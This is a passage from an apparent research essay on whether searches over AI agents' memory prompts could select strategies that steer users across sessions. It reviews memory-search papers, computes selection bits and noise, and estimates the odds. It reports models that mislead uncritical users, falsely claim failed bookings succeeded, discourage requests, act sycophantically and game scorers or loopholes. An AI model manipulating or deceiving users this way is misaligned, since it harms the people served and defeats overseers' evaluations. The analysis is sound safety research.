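Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users became more interested in whatever type of article the service put at the top. They were more likely to return if they were already interested in that type, and less likely if they disliked it. A small neural network learned to predict which article each user would click. Every ten steps, the outer loop compared the accuracy of 20 of these networks and copied the best over the worst. It did not change the learning rates, so selection acted only on the networks' weights.

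Selection raised accuracy faster and changed the audience faster. Users' interests moved further from where they started, and after a few hundred steps the audience was typically almost entirely one type of user. Faster learning might by itself cause faster change, so the researchers also compared systems at equal accuracy. The selected networks had changed their audiences less than ordinary ones at accuracies below about 60%, but more at higher accuracies.

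The researchers conclude that only relatively strong predictors can exploit the incentive. This is plausible, but accuracy also rises when the audience becomes easier to predict, so it isn't a reliable measure of ability here. Some networks may have passed 60% accuracy because their audiences had already changed. The simulation also guarantees some change in the audience whatever the training method. The result depended on starting with a roughly even mix of users and on that mix changing faster than individual users' interests.

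Context swapping didn't noticeably reduce the change in this simulation, the experiment that most resembled a real product. When the researchers used it without selection, it mainly slowed learning. They think the method was unsuitable because the audiences in different environments became less alike, so the best prediction in one environment could be wrong in the next.

### How late can the payoff come?

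Engineers who use population-based training usually complain that it favors short-term gains too much. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) gives the example of the learning rate. Lowering it improves performance immediately, so population-based training lowers it from the start, whereas good manual schedules keep it high for much longer and end up with better networks. *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (2025) attributes the problem to selecting on performance over a short interval, which eliminates settings that would have done better later. It proposes comparing some groups of learners less often.

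This is compatible with the prisoner's dilemma results. The benefit of cooperation begins after one step and continues, so a consistent cooperator already has a higher average score when the outer loop compares the population. A high learning rate may help only after many comparisons, and by then the outer loop has discarded the networks that used it. An outer loop can therefore favor a strategy with a delayed benefit if enough of the benefit arrives before the loop eliminates the strategy's users.

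For a memory search, the horizon depends partly on the number of sessions in the benchmark. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) shows that a longer horizon can make influencing people either more or less attractive. In one of its examples, leaving a person alone gives a reward of 1 per step. Influencing the person gives a reward of -10 on each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, until the rewards become negative.

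| Number of steps scored | Total without influence | Total with influence |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | −11 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 10 |
| 15 | 15 | 19 |
| 16 | 16 | 15 |

Influence is the better strategy for horizons of 6 to 15 steps, but not for shorter or longer ones. If a memory benchmark had the same payoffs, a search that tested prompts over ten sessions would favor this strategy, but one that tested them over five would not. A search that used more than 15 sessions would not favor it either, but only because the example assumes that the influence eventually backfires. The paper proves, for a simplified class of problems, that influence is optimal over a long enough horizon if it permanently allows a higher average reward.

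Short horizons can also be unsafe. Clickbait gets clicks immediately but erodes the user's trust later, so a system that counts only the next click will favor it. YouTube experimented with longer horizons partly to avoid this.

### Language models trained across episodes

No published study appears to have repeated the population-based test with language models. In the closest extension, *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained one language model to influence how another learned. Both were copies of a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, and they played the usual two-player prisoner's dilemma in episodes of 20 rounds. One player updated its weights after every episode to raise its own reward. The other, called the shaper, updated only after five episodes, to raise its total reward across all of them. The shaper's prompt included a running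 count of earlier outcomes.

Two ordinary learners ended up defecting against each other and earned 1.00 per round each. The shaper earned 3.96 per round, while its opponent earned 0.10. During training, the shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept the opponent cooperating, and finally reduced it further. Giving an ordinary learner a summary of past play without the longer horizon didn't produce this effect.

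The same method could also help both players. In a stag hunt, where the players do best if both choose the riskier option, two ordinary learners averaged 1.30 each, but with a shaper both players averaged 3.96.

These results show that a language model can learn to influence another learner over several episodes. They don't show that selection would find such a strategy by accident, because Garcia Segura and colleagues lengthened the horizon on purpose and used gradients in both loops. The experiment is therefore closer to the REINFORCE control than to population-based training. It also used only one small model, and each of the model's moves was a single token.

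Other researchers also openly train language models for later payoffs. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) trained agents across several attempts at a task, so that they could benefit from exploring first. These agents succeeded at Minesweeper within three attempts 74.4% of the time, compared with 60.4% for agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and given the same kind of memory between attempts. *Learning to Remember* (2026) is closer to memory design. It rewards each note-writing session according to how accurately the agent later answers questions. The training compares those answers with reference answers, so the later payoff in this case comes from storing useful information.

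Developers can also lengthen a horizon without meaning to. Carlsmith distinguishes the period a developer calls an episode from the period over which training puts pressure on the model. In his example, 1,000 agents play 100 games of StarCraft each, and the developer keeps whichever agent does best in the last game. The developer may think of each game as an episode, but the selection favors an agent that sacrifices early games to do better in the last one. A memory search has the same structure if the agent treats each session as a separate task and the developer ranks prompts by their scores over 20 sessions.

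### How far the result carries over to memory prompts

The unit tests were meant to be easy. Half of the starting policies cooperated more often than they defected, so finding one took about one bit of selection. Finding a policy that cooperated at least 90% of the time took only about 6.2 bits. The outer loop mainly kept cooperation in the population while the inner loop pushed policies toward defection.

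A steering strategy in a memory prompt may be far rarer, especially if it needs several coordinated sentences. The experiments don't estimate how often a language model would propose one.

In other respects, a memory search might favor steering more than the unit tests favored cooperation. Carlsmith argues that outer loops may apply much weaker pressure than gradient descent, but a search over memory prompts leaves the model's weights fixed, so no gradient opposes it. If the benchmark adds up scores across sessions, it also rewards later payoffs directly, and the search doesn't have to rely on the correlation that Krueger and colleagues identified. Steering may not require a sacrifice either, because an agent can help fully in one session and still write a note that changes what it offers in the next.

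Such a note might also have a larger effect in more capable models, since Liang and colleagues found that notes from test repairs increased cheating more in the stronger Claude Sonnet and Opus models than in the weaker ones. But a search first has to generate a prompt that produces the right kind of note. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of 10 had a 99.9% chance of including at least one learner that leaned toward cooperation. A search over 200 memory prompts would have the same chance of including a steering strategy only if about one prompt in 29 contained one.

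## What do published searches over agent memory select for?

Most published searches over agent memory select for accurate answers to questions about recorded conversations. A memory design can't score higher on these questions by steering users, because the users' words were fixed before the search began. The searches are also small. The four described here tested 8 to 60 designs for each reported result. Much of the winning designs' quality came from the language model that proposed them.

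### What the searches change and what they find

Ding and colleagues' system, MAPE, searches the widest space. Each candidate is a program that builds a memory from a conversation history, retrieves evidence for a question and composes that evidence into text for the model that answers. The answering model and its prompt stay fixed. The proposer, Claude Opus 4.8, can read the code and results of every earlier program and writes one new program per step. A separate agent then diagnoses the new program's failures. One version of the search optimizes only for accuracy and starts from a program that stores nothing. Another also optimizes for low running costs.

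On LoCoMo questions that the search had not used, the accuracy-only winner answered 87.9% correctly. The strongest alternative, which gives the model the whole conversation, scored 80.9%. On LongMemEval the winner scored 77%, compared with 66% for a plain similarity search over raw messages.

All the selected programs keep the raw conversation and handle different types of question differently. To count how many times something happened, the LongMemEval winner extracts matching items from each session, removes duplicates and counts them in code. For questions about dates, it converts phrases such as "last week" into calendar dates. When Ding and colleagues withheld the raw messages from the winner's evidence, accuracy fell by 6.5 points on LongMemEval and 12.2 points on LoCoMo. Adding the winner's question-handling stage to five hand-designed memory systems improved all five, by 2.75 to 9.25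 points. These are real improvements in memory, but the cost measure leaves out storage, so the search doesn't penalize a program for keeping everything a user has said.

*EVOLVEMEM* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) searches mainly over settings, such as how many memories each of three search methods returns, how to combine the results and what style of answer to give. Each type of question has its own values for these settings. In each round, a language model reads a log of every question, answer and reference answer, then proposes one new configuration. If the score drops by more than a point, the system returns to the best configuration so far.

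Over seven rounds, the LoCoMo score rose from 30.5 to 54.3. The score is F1, which measures an answer's word overlap with the reference answer. When random changes replaced the language model's diagnosis of failures, the final score was only 44.7, so the diagnosis seems to help a lot. The system still scored 52.3 with self-evolution removed entirely, which is harder to explain. That version may have kept components that the search had activated, in which case the comparison is weak evidence about the value of searching.

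In one example from the paper, the search adapted to the scoring rule. The question was what Melanie's family did while camping. In the third round, the system answered "explored nature, roasted marshmallows, went on a hike" and scored 0.94. The reference answer had an "and" before the last item. The score rose to 1.00 after the proposer changed the answer style for that type of question to require the "and".

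*MemEvolve* (2025) searches over memory systems for agents that research questions on the web. Each candidate is code that encodes, stores and retrieves experiences and tidies the store. GPT-5-mini examines an agent's transcripts and writes three variants of the current design. The search ranks them by success, cost and delay, and keeps one. This cycle runs three times. Starting from a design that couldn't absorb new experience, one search produced a system that saves written lessons and reusable tools and periodically cleans up its database.

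With the same agent and model, the evolved memory raised success by 3.5 to 5 points on three benchmarks that the search had not used. These gains are more convincing than their size suggests, because scores rose in all 16 combinations of agent setup and benchmark in the main comparison, including those with two other language models. Several hand-designed memory systems lowered the score on at least one benchmark.

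In *Learning to Continually Learn via Meta-learning Agentic Memory Designs*, Xiong, Hu and Clune (2026) ran a similar search on four text-based games, with GPT-5 as the proposer and 43 designs per game. The winning designs raised average success from 6.1% to 12.3% with a weak agent and from 41.1% to 53.9% with a stronger one. They stored room layouts and object positions in games about handling objects, and strategies in puzzle and dungeon games.

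### The budgets in bits

The table converts the first three searches into selection bits. The MAPE rows are for the accuracy-only version.

| Search | Candidates | Test for each candidate | Total results scored | Bits if drawn all at once | Most bits over rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPE on LoCoMo | 60, in three runs | 233 questions | 13,980 | 5.9 | 61 per run |
| MAPE on LongMemEval | 20 | 100 questions | 2,000 | 4.3 | 61 |
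| EvolveMem on LoCoMo | 8, including the start | 1,986 questions | 15,888 | 3.0 | 7 |
| MemEvolve | 9 | 60 tasks | 540 | 3.2 | 4.8 |

The last column depends on how each search chooses what to build on. MemEvolve keeps one of three designs, which supplies 1.58 bits per generation. EvolveMem keeps or rejects a single change, which supplies at most 1 bit per round. In MAPE, the proposer can build on any earlier program. At step t it has t programs to choose from, so its choice supplies at most log2 t bits. Over 20 steps, that adds up to at most log2(20!), or 61 bits.

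MAPE stayed far below that ceiling on LoCoMo. Its accuracy-only winner appeared at step 7, and choosing parents up to then could have supplied at most 12.3 bits. Picking the final program from 60 adds at most 5.9 more. Blind edits to a program that stores nothing would almost never produce a working question-answering pipeline in seven steps, so most of the design must have come from the proposer's knowledge and its reading of the results.

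The candidate counts are low partly because each proposal takes a lot of work. MAPE allows its proposer up to 80 turns and 45 minutes per program, and its diagnosis agent up to 30 minutes more. A 20-step run could therefore take 25 hours, not counting the time to test the programs.

### How far luck can carry a candidate

An accuracy score from N independent questions has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is the true accuracy. MAPE's LongMemEval search set has 100 questions, so the standard error is 4.6 points for a program that answers 70% correctly. The highest of 20 independent normal draws averages 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. If all 20 programs had this same true accuracy and their errors were unrelated, the highest score would exceed the average by 8.6 points through luck alone.

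In fact, the programs all answer the same questions, so a hard set lowers every score. Suppose that for any two programs, one is right and the other wrong on 21 questions out of 100. The correlation between their results is then 0.5, and the lead due to luck shrinks by a factor of √0.5, to about 6 points. That is still more than half of the 11-point advantage that the winner later showed over the strongest alternative.

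LoCoMo's search set has more questions, but they come from only two conversations. If a program has trouble with one speaker's way of talking, it will get many questions wrong together. If the 233 questions were independent, the standard error at 80% accuracy would be 2.6 points. Even a correlation of 0.02 between answers from the same conversation would raise it to about 4.8 points.

MemEvolve has the noisiest selection of the three. With 60 tasks and a 70% success rate, the standard error is 5.9 points, and the best of three equally good designs would score about 5 points above their average if their errors were independent. A lead that large in one generation is therefore weak evidence of a better design. The search reuses 20 tasks from the previous iteration to steady comparisons between iterations, but the other 40 are new each time.

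Repeating a test removes only some of this noise. Xiong and colleagues ran the scored phase three times and reported the standard error across runs. That error reflects the randomness in the agent's behavior on those tasks, but not the chance involved in which tasks were chosen for the test.

### What held-out questions correct

Testing the winner on new questions removes the advantage it gained by suiting the old ones. MAPE does this on 1,307 LoCoMo questions from eight other conversations and on 400 LongMemEval questions. But Ding and colleagues also used these questions to choose the final program from a shortlist, so luck still inflates its score a little. On LongMemEval, the shortlist had four or five programs and the standard error was 2.1 points, so choosing among equally good programs would add at most about 2.4 points on average, much less than the 11-point lead.

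EvolveMem's main result has no such protection. The paper reports the score on all 1,986 LoCoMo questions and describes no separate set for the search, and the search's proposer reads the reference answers. Liu and colleagues also applied the LoCoMo configuration unchanged to another benchmark, MemBench, where it scored 54.3%. They call this effective transfer, but in their main MemBench comparison two simple baselines scored 57.1% and a configuration evolved on MemBench itself scored 67.9%. That comparison used 28 questions, so the evolved system answered 19 correctly and the baselines 16 each. The 54.3% doesn't match any whole number of correct answers out of 28, so the transfer test may have used a different sample.

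Testing on new questions from the same benchmark also can't reveal whether a design suits only that benchmark. The winner of MAPE's accuracy-only run on LoCoMo scored 65.5% on LongMemEval, slightly below the plain similarity search. The program evolved on LongMemEval scored 77% with the same answering model, so about 11 points of its score reflect its fit to LongMemEval's types of question and conversation. Some of this fit is useful specialization, but held-out LongMemEval questions can't show how much of it would carry over to other users.

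The judge's preferences persist in the same way. MAPE uses GPT-5 mini to mark answers both during the search and afterward. If the search selected a program that phrases answers the way this judge favors, as happened in Wahi's search over prompts, the held-out score would include that gain. In an interactive benchmark, gains from steering users could also carry over to new users.

### Why recorded conversations can't reward steering

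LoCoMo consists of ten conversations, each between two speakers and spread over 19 to 32 sessions. The agent under test takes no part in them. LongMemEval uses conversations between a user and an assistant, but another system supplied the assistant's replies in advance. According to *Joint Optimization of Multi-agent Memory System* (2026), the benchmark pairs 500 manually written questions with histories of about 115,000 tokens each, or about 1.5 million in a larger version.

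If a memory program's instructions included "encourage the user to bring simpler requests," the next session in the history and the questions at the end would stay the same. The instruction couldn't make anything easier, and it might slightly lower the score by distracting the model from recording facts.

Selection therefore doesn't favor steering here. If 1% of proposals contain a steering instruction that has no other effect, then the winning program has a 1% chance of containing one, whether the search tries 60 candidates or 60 million. Adding generations doesn't change that chance, because the instruction doesn't affect which programs are selected in any round.

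The instruction could still spread by accident if proposals that contain it also tend to lead to better notes. This might happen if the proposer is very responsive to what users like, since it might then write both the instruction and better guidance for taking notes. But the search would not test whether the steering worked, so it would not tend to find wording that influenced anyone.

The absence of steering in MAPE's winners is therefore not evidence that steering is rare or hard to find, because the incentive, in Krueger and colleagues' terms, isn't present. A developer could run MAPE on LoCoMo for a thousand steps and learn nothing about what the same search would select with users who respond.

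### Tests in which earlier outputs matter

Other evaluations let an agent's output affect later sessions, but to very different degrees.

| Evaluation | What earlier output can change | What a search could reward |
|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo and LongMemEval | The agent's notes | Recording and finding facts |
| MemEvolve's stream of tasks | Notes available for later tasks | Lessons that carry over |
| AMemGym | A simulated user's replies within a session | Questions that draw out useful facts |
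| MemoryArena | The situation a later task starts from | Early choices that make later tasks easier |
| Ratings from real users | What users ask for and whether they return | Better help, or easier requests |

In MemEvolve, each candidate starts with an empty memory that fills up as the agent works through its tasks. Notes from earlier tasks can help with later ones, but they can't influence which tasks come later. The main opportunity for cheating is in the candidate's code, because the proposer reads transcripts of the previous iteration's tasks and 20 of those tasks reappear in the next. A program could therefore contain hints for a third of its own test. *MemEvolve* doesn't report that this happened, and such hints wouldn't explain the gains on other benchmarks.

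Xiong and colleagues allowed even less feedback during their search. They filled each memory from one set of tasks, froze it and scored the agent on a second set. They did this to reduce variance, but it also kept the agent's actions in one scored task from affecting another.

The simulated users in AMemGym reply to the assistant, but Cheng and colleagues fix each user's circumstances, including how they change over time, before the conversations begin. Human annotators checked 748 items from 40 conversations for contradictions between what the users said and the facts assigned to them, and the average consistency score was 99.2%. A memory test needs this stability because its answer key would otherwise be wrong. But the same stability prevents an assistant from changing what its users want. It can at most get them to explain their circumstances more clearly, which a designer would presumably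 welcome.

AMemGym's experiment with memory prompts also involved no selection. Each cycle's rewritten prompt replaced the previous one whether or not it scored higher, so the gain came entirely from the proposer's rewrites. Full feedback included the names of the hidden facts that the benchmark tracks, and some of those names appeared in the rewritten prompts. Giving the proposer only the questions produced the same final memory score of 0.197.

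MemoryArena comes closer to rewarding steering. The linked tasks by He and colleagues include web navigation, planning under a person's preferences and formal reasoning, and a search could select a memory design that leads the agent to make early choices that keep later steps easy. This would often just be good planning. It would become a problem if an early choice was worse for the person the agent was serving and the score didn't reflect that loss. Even then, the agent would be influencing the state of a task, and the task writers had already decided what it would have to do next.

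Live use removes that restriction. If a company ranked memory prompts by customer satisfaction or return visits, a prompt could score higher by changing what customers asked for or which customers stayed. None of the four searches did this. But Xiong and colleagues describe their fixed set of learning tasks as a limitation, and say an ideal system would improve its memory design online as it encounters new tasks. They didn't attempt this because testing every design that way would take too much computation. They ran all generated code in isolation and inspected the winning designs for harmful actions such as prompt injection, which means inserting unauthorized instructions into a model's input.

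### Training the model that writes the notes

Developers can also use gradient training to improve how a model manages its memory. In Memory-R1, one model learns when to add, update or delete an entry and when to change nothing, while another learns to answer questions using the resulting memory. The training rewards correct final answers. *Mem-α* (2025) describes a model that inserts, updates and deletes entries as it reads a series of conversations. A separate question-answering process then tests the finished memory, and the accuracy of its answers is part of the reward.

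It is hard to tell how much of Memory-R1's improvement comes from better notes, because the model that reads them is also trained. *Hy-Memory-30B-A3B* (2026) raises this problem and avoids it by training only the model that writes the notes. Memory-R1's LoCoMo scores need particular care, because *DeltaMem* (2026) reports that Memory-R1's models were trained directly on that benchmark.

These methods can make more use of a modest number of rewards than selection can. LoCoMo has 1,540 non-adversarial questions, or 154 per conversation. Training on one conversation, with eight attempts at each question, would produce 1,232 right-or-wrong rewards per pass. These carry at most 1,232 bits, and every reward can adjust the weights. A single MAPE run on LoCoMo collects more feedback, 4,660 marked answers, but picking the best of its 20 programs uses at most 4.3 bits of it. The rest can influence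 the design only through the proposer's choices.

This kind of training also has a long horizon by design. *All-in-One Memory* (2026) describes two systems, MEM1 and MemAgent, that pass later rewards back to earlier memory decisions. In Mem-α, training can credit a note from the first conversation for a correct answer given after the last one. Krueger and colleagues needed an outer loop to make myopic learners respond to later rewards, but in these systems the inner loop already does this.

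Mem-α's training doesn't reward steering because its conversations, like LoCoMo's, are fixed in advance and don't depend on what the model writes. If a developer replaced them with users who respond to the model, and rewarded success in later sessions, the same algorithm would reinforce any early note that led to easier requests. No proposer would need to write out the whole strategy, because a slight tendency to write such notes could grow over many updates.

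Some newer methods reward each memory decision more directly. DeltaMem compares the updated memory with a target version, and All-in-One Memory uses a reward model to judge every action on the memory. *All-in-One Memory* presents finer-grained feedback as a way to improve credit assignment over long sequences of notes. Such feedback could also weaken the incentive to steer, as long as the reward doesn't depend on what users do next.

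## Could a search of realistic size find a steering strategy?

A search over 200 memory prompts would have about a 5% chance of ending with a steering prompt if one proposal in 1,000 contained a steering strategy that raised scores by 10 points. The chance would be more than a third if one proposal in 100 did, and close to zero if one in a million did. These figures are calculated from assumed inputs, because no published experiment appears to have measured how often a proposer writes steering strategies into memory prompts.

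The estimate depends on whether steering can raise the evaluation score, the base rate p of steering, the number of candidates n, and the size of steering's advantage relative to the noise in the scores.

### Can steering raise the score?

Most published searches can't find a steering strategy. In the typical search that *SelfMem* (2026) describes, a language model repairs an agent's memory strategy after each attempt, and the next attempt reruns the same training conversation from scratch.

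A search would have more to exploit in the benchmark from *MultiSessionCollab* (Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues, 2026), which uses simulated users. Each user brings 20 problems to the agent, one per session, and has three fixed preferences about how the agent should communicate. The problems are chosen at random, so an agent can't attract easier ones. But two of the benchmark's three measures are how often users correct the agent and how many turns they take, and a note that discouraged users from complaining could improve both without improving the help. Some of this would probably show up in the third measure, the accuracy of the user's final answer.

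Real users can reward much more. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports how OpenAI chose the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025. Engineers made many versions, kept a handful that did best on tests of intelligence and safety, and tried those on some users. Users were more likely to return daily to a version called HH, and OpenAI released it over the objections of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone.

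Picking one version out of five provides only 2.3 bits of selection. That was enough because sycophancy was probably already common among the candidates. OpenAI's teams later concluded that training had given too much weight to conversations users liked. The selection was between model weights rather than memory prompts, although OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that user memory sometimes made the sycophancy worse.

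### How likely is a steering prompt to appear?

If proposals are independent, the chance that at least one of n contains a steering strategy is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Base rate of steering | 10 candidates | 100 candidates | 1,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9.6% | 63% | 99.996% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 in a million | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |

The n-fold bound says that the search selects a steering prompt with probability at most np, where n is the number of candidates and p is the base rate of steering prompts. For 100 candidates and a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the bound is 10%, slightly above the 9.5% chance that the candidates include a steering prompt. If steering had no effect on the score, the chance of selecting one would be 0.1%. The larger the score advantage from steering, the closer that chance gets to 9.5%.

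Some real searches are near the left of the table. In *MEME* (2026), an automatic optimizer for memory prompts ran for two steps with four candidates each. Eight independent candidates would have a 0.8% chance of including a strategy with a base rate of 1 in 1,000.

There is little basis for choosing a row of the table. *HoMe* (2026) searched over eight edits to an assistant's prompts, including instructions to search under exact names and aliases, date each record, and decline to answer without direct evidence. But even if a developer found no steering in eight proposals, the true rate of steering proposals could be as high as 31% at 95% confidence.

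Measured rates of related behavior vary widely. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), agents built on different models exploited flaws in their tasks at rates from 0% to 13.9%. In *PrefPO* (2026), a language model judged whether optimized prompts gamed the criteria used to score them. It flagged 86% of the prompts from one optimizer and 37% of those from another, but also 12.8% of the original prompts. If all the flags on original prompts were false alarms and the judge missed no gaming, the true rates would be about 84% and 28%. The rates may be lower among fresh proposals, which haven't yet been through optimization. Gaming a written criterion is also much simpler than steering a user across sessions.

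### When luck beats the steering prompt

Suppose a search tests 200 memory prompts, one of which contains a steering strategy that raises its true score by 10 points. The other 199 are equally good, and testing adds a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. On average, the highest score among the 199 will be about 13.7 points above that prompt's true value, which is more than the steering prompt's 10-point advantage.

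The steering prompt can benefit from luck too, so it still wins about 25% of the time, compared with 0.5% without the advantage. The table shows the win rate under other assumptions.

| Other 199 prompts | Test error | Chance that steering wins |
|---|---|---|
| Equally good | 5 points | 25% |
| Equally good | 2.5 points | 88% |
| True scores vary by 5 points | 5 points | 11% |
| True scores vary by 5 points | None | 25% |

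The 5% figure at the start of this section comes from the first row. With a base rate of 1 in 1,000, a search over 200 prompts has an 18% chance of including a steering strategy, which then has about a 25% chance of winning. Running four times as many tests would halve the error and raise the overall chance to about 16%. In the last two rows, the steering prompt also has to beat prompts that are actually better at taking notes.

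An error of 5 points is realistic for small tests. *HoMe* scored every candidate prompt on the same 50 cases. If those cases were pass-or-fail and a prompt passed 66% of them, the standard error of its score would be 6.7 points, although sharing cases cancels part of that error when prompts are compared. The instruction to decline without direct evidence lowered the score by 5.4 points, so even that change may have been partly chance.

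*MemSteer* (2026) shows that a lead of a few points can vanish when a design is tested on other users. A shared memory design answered about 19 more of 679 questions correctly than the baseline for the six users involved in optimizing it, but one fewer of 626 for four other users.

### What would raise the estimate?

The calculation treats steering as a single strategy that either appears complete or not at all. Suppose instead that it has two parts, each of which appears independently in one proposal out of 100. If only the complete strategy raises the score, 200 proposals have a 2% chance of including it. If each part raises the score on its own and the search keeps each one it finds, it has a 75% chance of finding both within 200 proposals.

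A proposer that reads transcripts can also raise p itself. Wahi reports that an optimizer identified the keywords a judge favored before making a prompt edit that caused an agent to copy them.

The closest published case to a steering prompt is in *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, by Caleb Biddulph and colleagues. They used GEPA, the prompt optimizer that reads transcripts, in a setting where simulated users asked about false or speculative ideas. Stored memories showed that some users followed AI advice uncritically and others checked it. The researchers deliberately rewarded the model for agreeing with the uncritical users.

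GEPA produced a prompt that told the model to scan the memories before answering. If the user had consulted professionals or checked facts, the model was to say that the user's suspicion was wrong. If the user had acted on advice without review, the model was to say that the suspicion was true and supported by hidden knowledge. Blind edits would be very unlikely to produce a prompt that has the model use memories to decide whom to mislead.

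This still isn't cross-session steering, because the prompt read memories without writing any and the reward came from the current answer. To find a delayed effect, a proposer would have to connect a high score to a note from several sessions earlier, which is difficult with current tools. *MemTrace* (2026) reports that ordinary prompt optimizers fail on long records that span several sessions. Its method traces each error to the earliest operation that caused it, then rewrites only the prompts involved. This raised one memory system's score from 59.1% to 66.7% in three rounds, while optimization without the tracing lowered it to 44.7%. Better tracing helps fix mistakes, but a version that traced successes could also help a proposer identify which notes change users.

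Proposers don't have to invent engagement tactics either, because language models have almost certainly read about them. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* lists several that are familiar from consumer software, such as suggesting another question after fully answering the first, or avoiding "I don't know" so that the user doesn't try a competitor. If this prior knowledge raised the base rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, the overall estimate for 200 candidates would rise from 5% to about 37%.

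Safety training might make a proposer less willing to write down steering strategies, but its willingness also depends heavily on how the request is worded. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) found that models often refused direct requests to find loopholes in rules. They almost never refused when asked to get the highest score under the same rules, even though the resulting strategies used loopholes. A memory search uses the second kind of request.

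The number of searches matters as well. If 100 teams each ran the search described above, with independent results, there would be a 99% chance that at least one ended with a steering prompt. If the teams then shared prompts and adopted the one with the highest reported score, that would be another round of selection on the same flawed measure. However, the teams would probably use similar proposers, so they would share an unknown base rate. If that rate were one in a million, their 20,000 candidates would have only a 2% chance of including a steering strategy.

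Repeated updates to one product add up in a similar way. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* counts 92 changes to the coding agent Claude Code in October 2025. An accept-or-reject test supplies at most one bit, so testing every change this way would have supplied at most 92 bits that month. According to the post, such tests have low optimization power and probably haven't shaped models much so far. HH suggests that a few bits can matter when the candidates already have the trait.

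### What would lower the estimate?

Short benchmarks give a steering strategy less time to raise scores. Suppose a strategy has no effect for three sessions and then adds 10 points to every later one. Its average advantage is 4 points over five sessions and 8.5 points over 20. In the example with 199 equally good rivals and a 5-point error, its chance of winning would be about 3.5% in the short benchmark and 17% in the long one. But a short benchmark also makes it harder to find notes that are useful over the long term.

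A person can also review the winning prompt carefully, since each search produces only one. Biddulph and colleagues found that a significant majority of prompts that caused frequent reward hacking described the hack in plain English. Removing those instructions generally reduced hacking and preserved legitimate gains. If reviewers caught four out of five steering prompts, the 5% estimate would fall to 1%.

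Catching that many may be difficult. After some removals, leftover phrases still indirectly caused some hacking. A memory prompt can also look harmless but later lead the agent to write steering notes, so reviewers would have to read the notes as well. Wahi points out that limiting the size of each edit doesn't limit what many accepted edits can add up to. As HH showed, review helps only if reviewers can stop a release.

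Cost penalties have a less certain effect. On LongMemEval, the version of MAPE that optimized for both accuracy and cost selected a program that cost $5.76 per 1,000 questions, compared with $52.84 for the accuracy-only winner. Ding and colleagues report that the cheaper program saved money partly by making no language model calls while building the memory. Such a penalty might eliminate a strategy that analyzed every user in detail after every session. But a one-sentence instruction to encourage highly rated requests costs almost nothing. If easy requests also take less computation, a cost penalty would favor that strategy.

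Penalizing bad outcomes directly may also do less than expected. When Liu and colleagues multiplied the penalties in their scoring rules by up to 20, training took longer to find its first loophole but still found most of the known ones.

Restricting what the proposer can edit can also lower p. Cheng and colleagues let the proposer rewrite only the part of the memory prompt that lists types of information to remember. This rules out an explicit instruction to redirect users, although the proposer could still add "requests the user rates highly" to the list.

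### Reinforcement learning with the same reward

Liu and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of search methods. They built 72 simulated settings in which a model proposes a strategy under written rules and receives a score for the strategy's outcome. The 32 historical settings use real regulations with later fixes removed. The 20 synthetic settings use invented rules with planted loopholes, and the 20 fictional settings move those rules to imaginary worlds. Every method could generate the same number of strategies, and none was instructed to look for loopholes. The table gives the percentage of known loopholes that each method found.

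| Method | Historical | Synthetic | Fictional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 53.8 | 44.2 | 60.6 |
| Repeated prompting | 42.8 | 46.5 | 50.9 |
| Evolutionary search over prompts | 53.4 | 52.4 | 59.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.3 | 52.0 | 52.1 |

Reinforcement learning did best on real regulations, but best-of-n did best in the fictional settings. The model that best-of-n sampled from could evidently propose many of the loopholes before any training. After each round, the researchers added rules against the loopholes found so far. Repeated prompting and reinforcement learning had to work around these rules, but best-of-n did not, because it generated all its strategies at once. The percentages count loopholes found anywhere among a method's strategies, so they measure whether an exploit appears, not whether selection would keep it.

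Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to influence users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). The model behaved well in nearly all the tests at first but learned harmful behavior within a few rounds. Even when only 2% of users would reward such behavior, it learned to identify and target them.

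In one task, the model had to book travel with a tool that always failed. Users gave bad ratings when it admitted the failure, so it learned to claim success or to talk users out of the trip. The researchers then used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the false claims, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to detect. Discouraging a request the system can't fulfill closely resembles what the accounts assistant did when it discouraged its user from asking for help with account-matching.

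Most of these conversations lasted one or two turns. When Williams and colleagues tried to optimize over as many as 10 steps, training became unstable and harmful behavior did not increase significantly. Their results therefore show that gradient training can quickly find ways to influence ratings, but not that it can find strategies that take many sessions to work.

A reward for later sessions, like the one in *Learning to Remember*, would favor steering strategies if it came from live users' requests instead of fixed questions. Gradient training could then eventually exploit a much smaller advantage than best-of-n can. If steering adds only 1 point in the example with 199 equally good rivals, best-of-200 selects it 0.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% by chance. Reinforcement learning can accumulate evidence of the same advantage over thousands of runs, but at first it also depends on how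 often steering occurs. If steering occurs in one run out of 1,000, there would be about ten examples in 10,000 runs. If the scores of single runs vary by 5 points, the average of those ten is uncertain by 1.6 points, which is more than the 1-point advantage.

Reinforcement learning doesn't have to reward later outcomes. Mehri and colleagues trained models to write notes by rewarding them for accurately recording the preferences users expressed when correcting the agent. The reward depended on what users had already said, so a model couldn't increase it by changing their future requests. Adding memory lowered one model's task success by about 1 percentage point before this training and raised it by 3.4 points afterward.

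### Measurements that would replace the guesses

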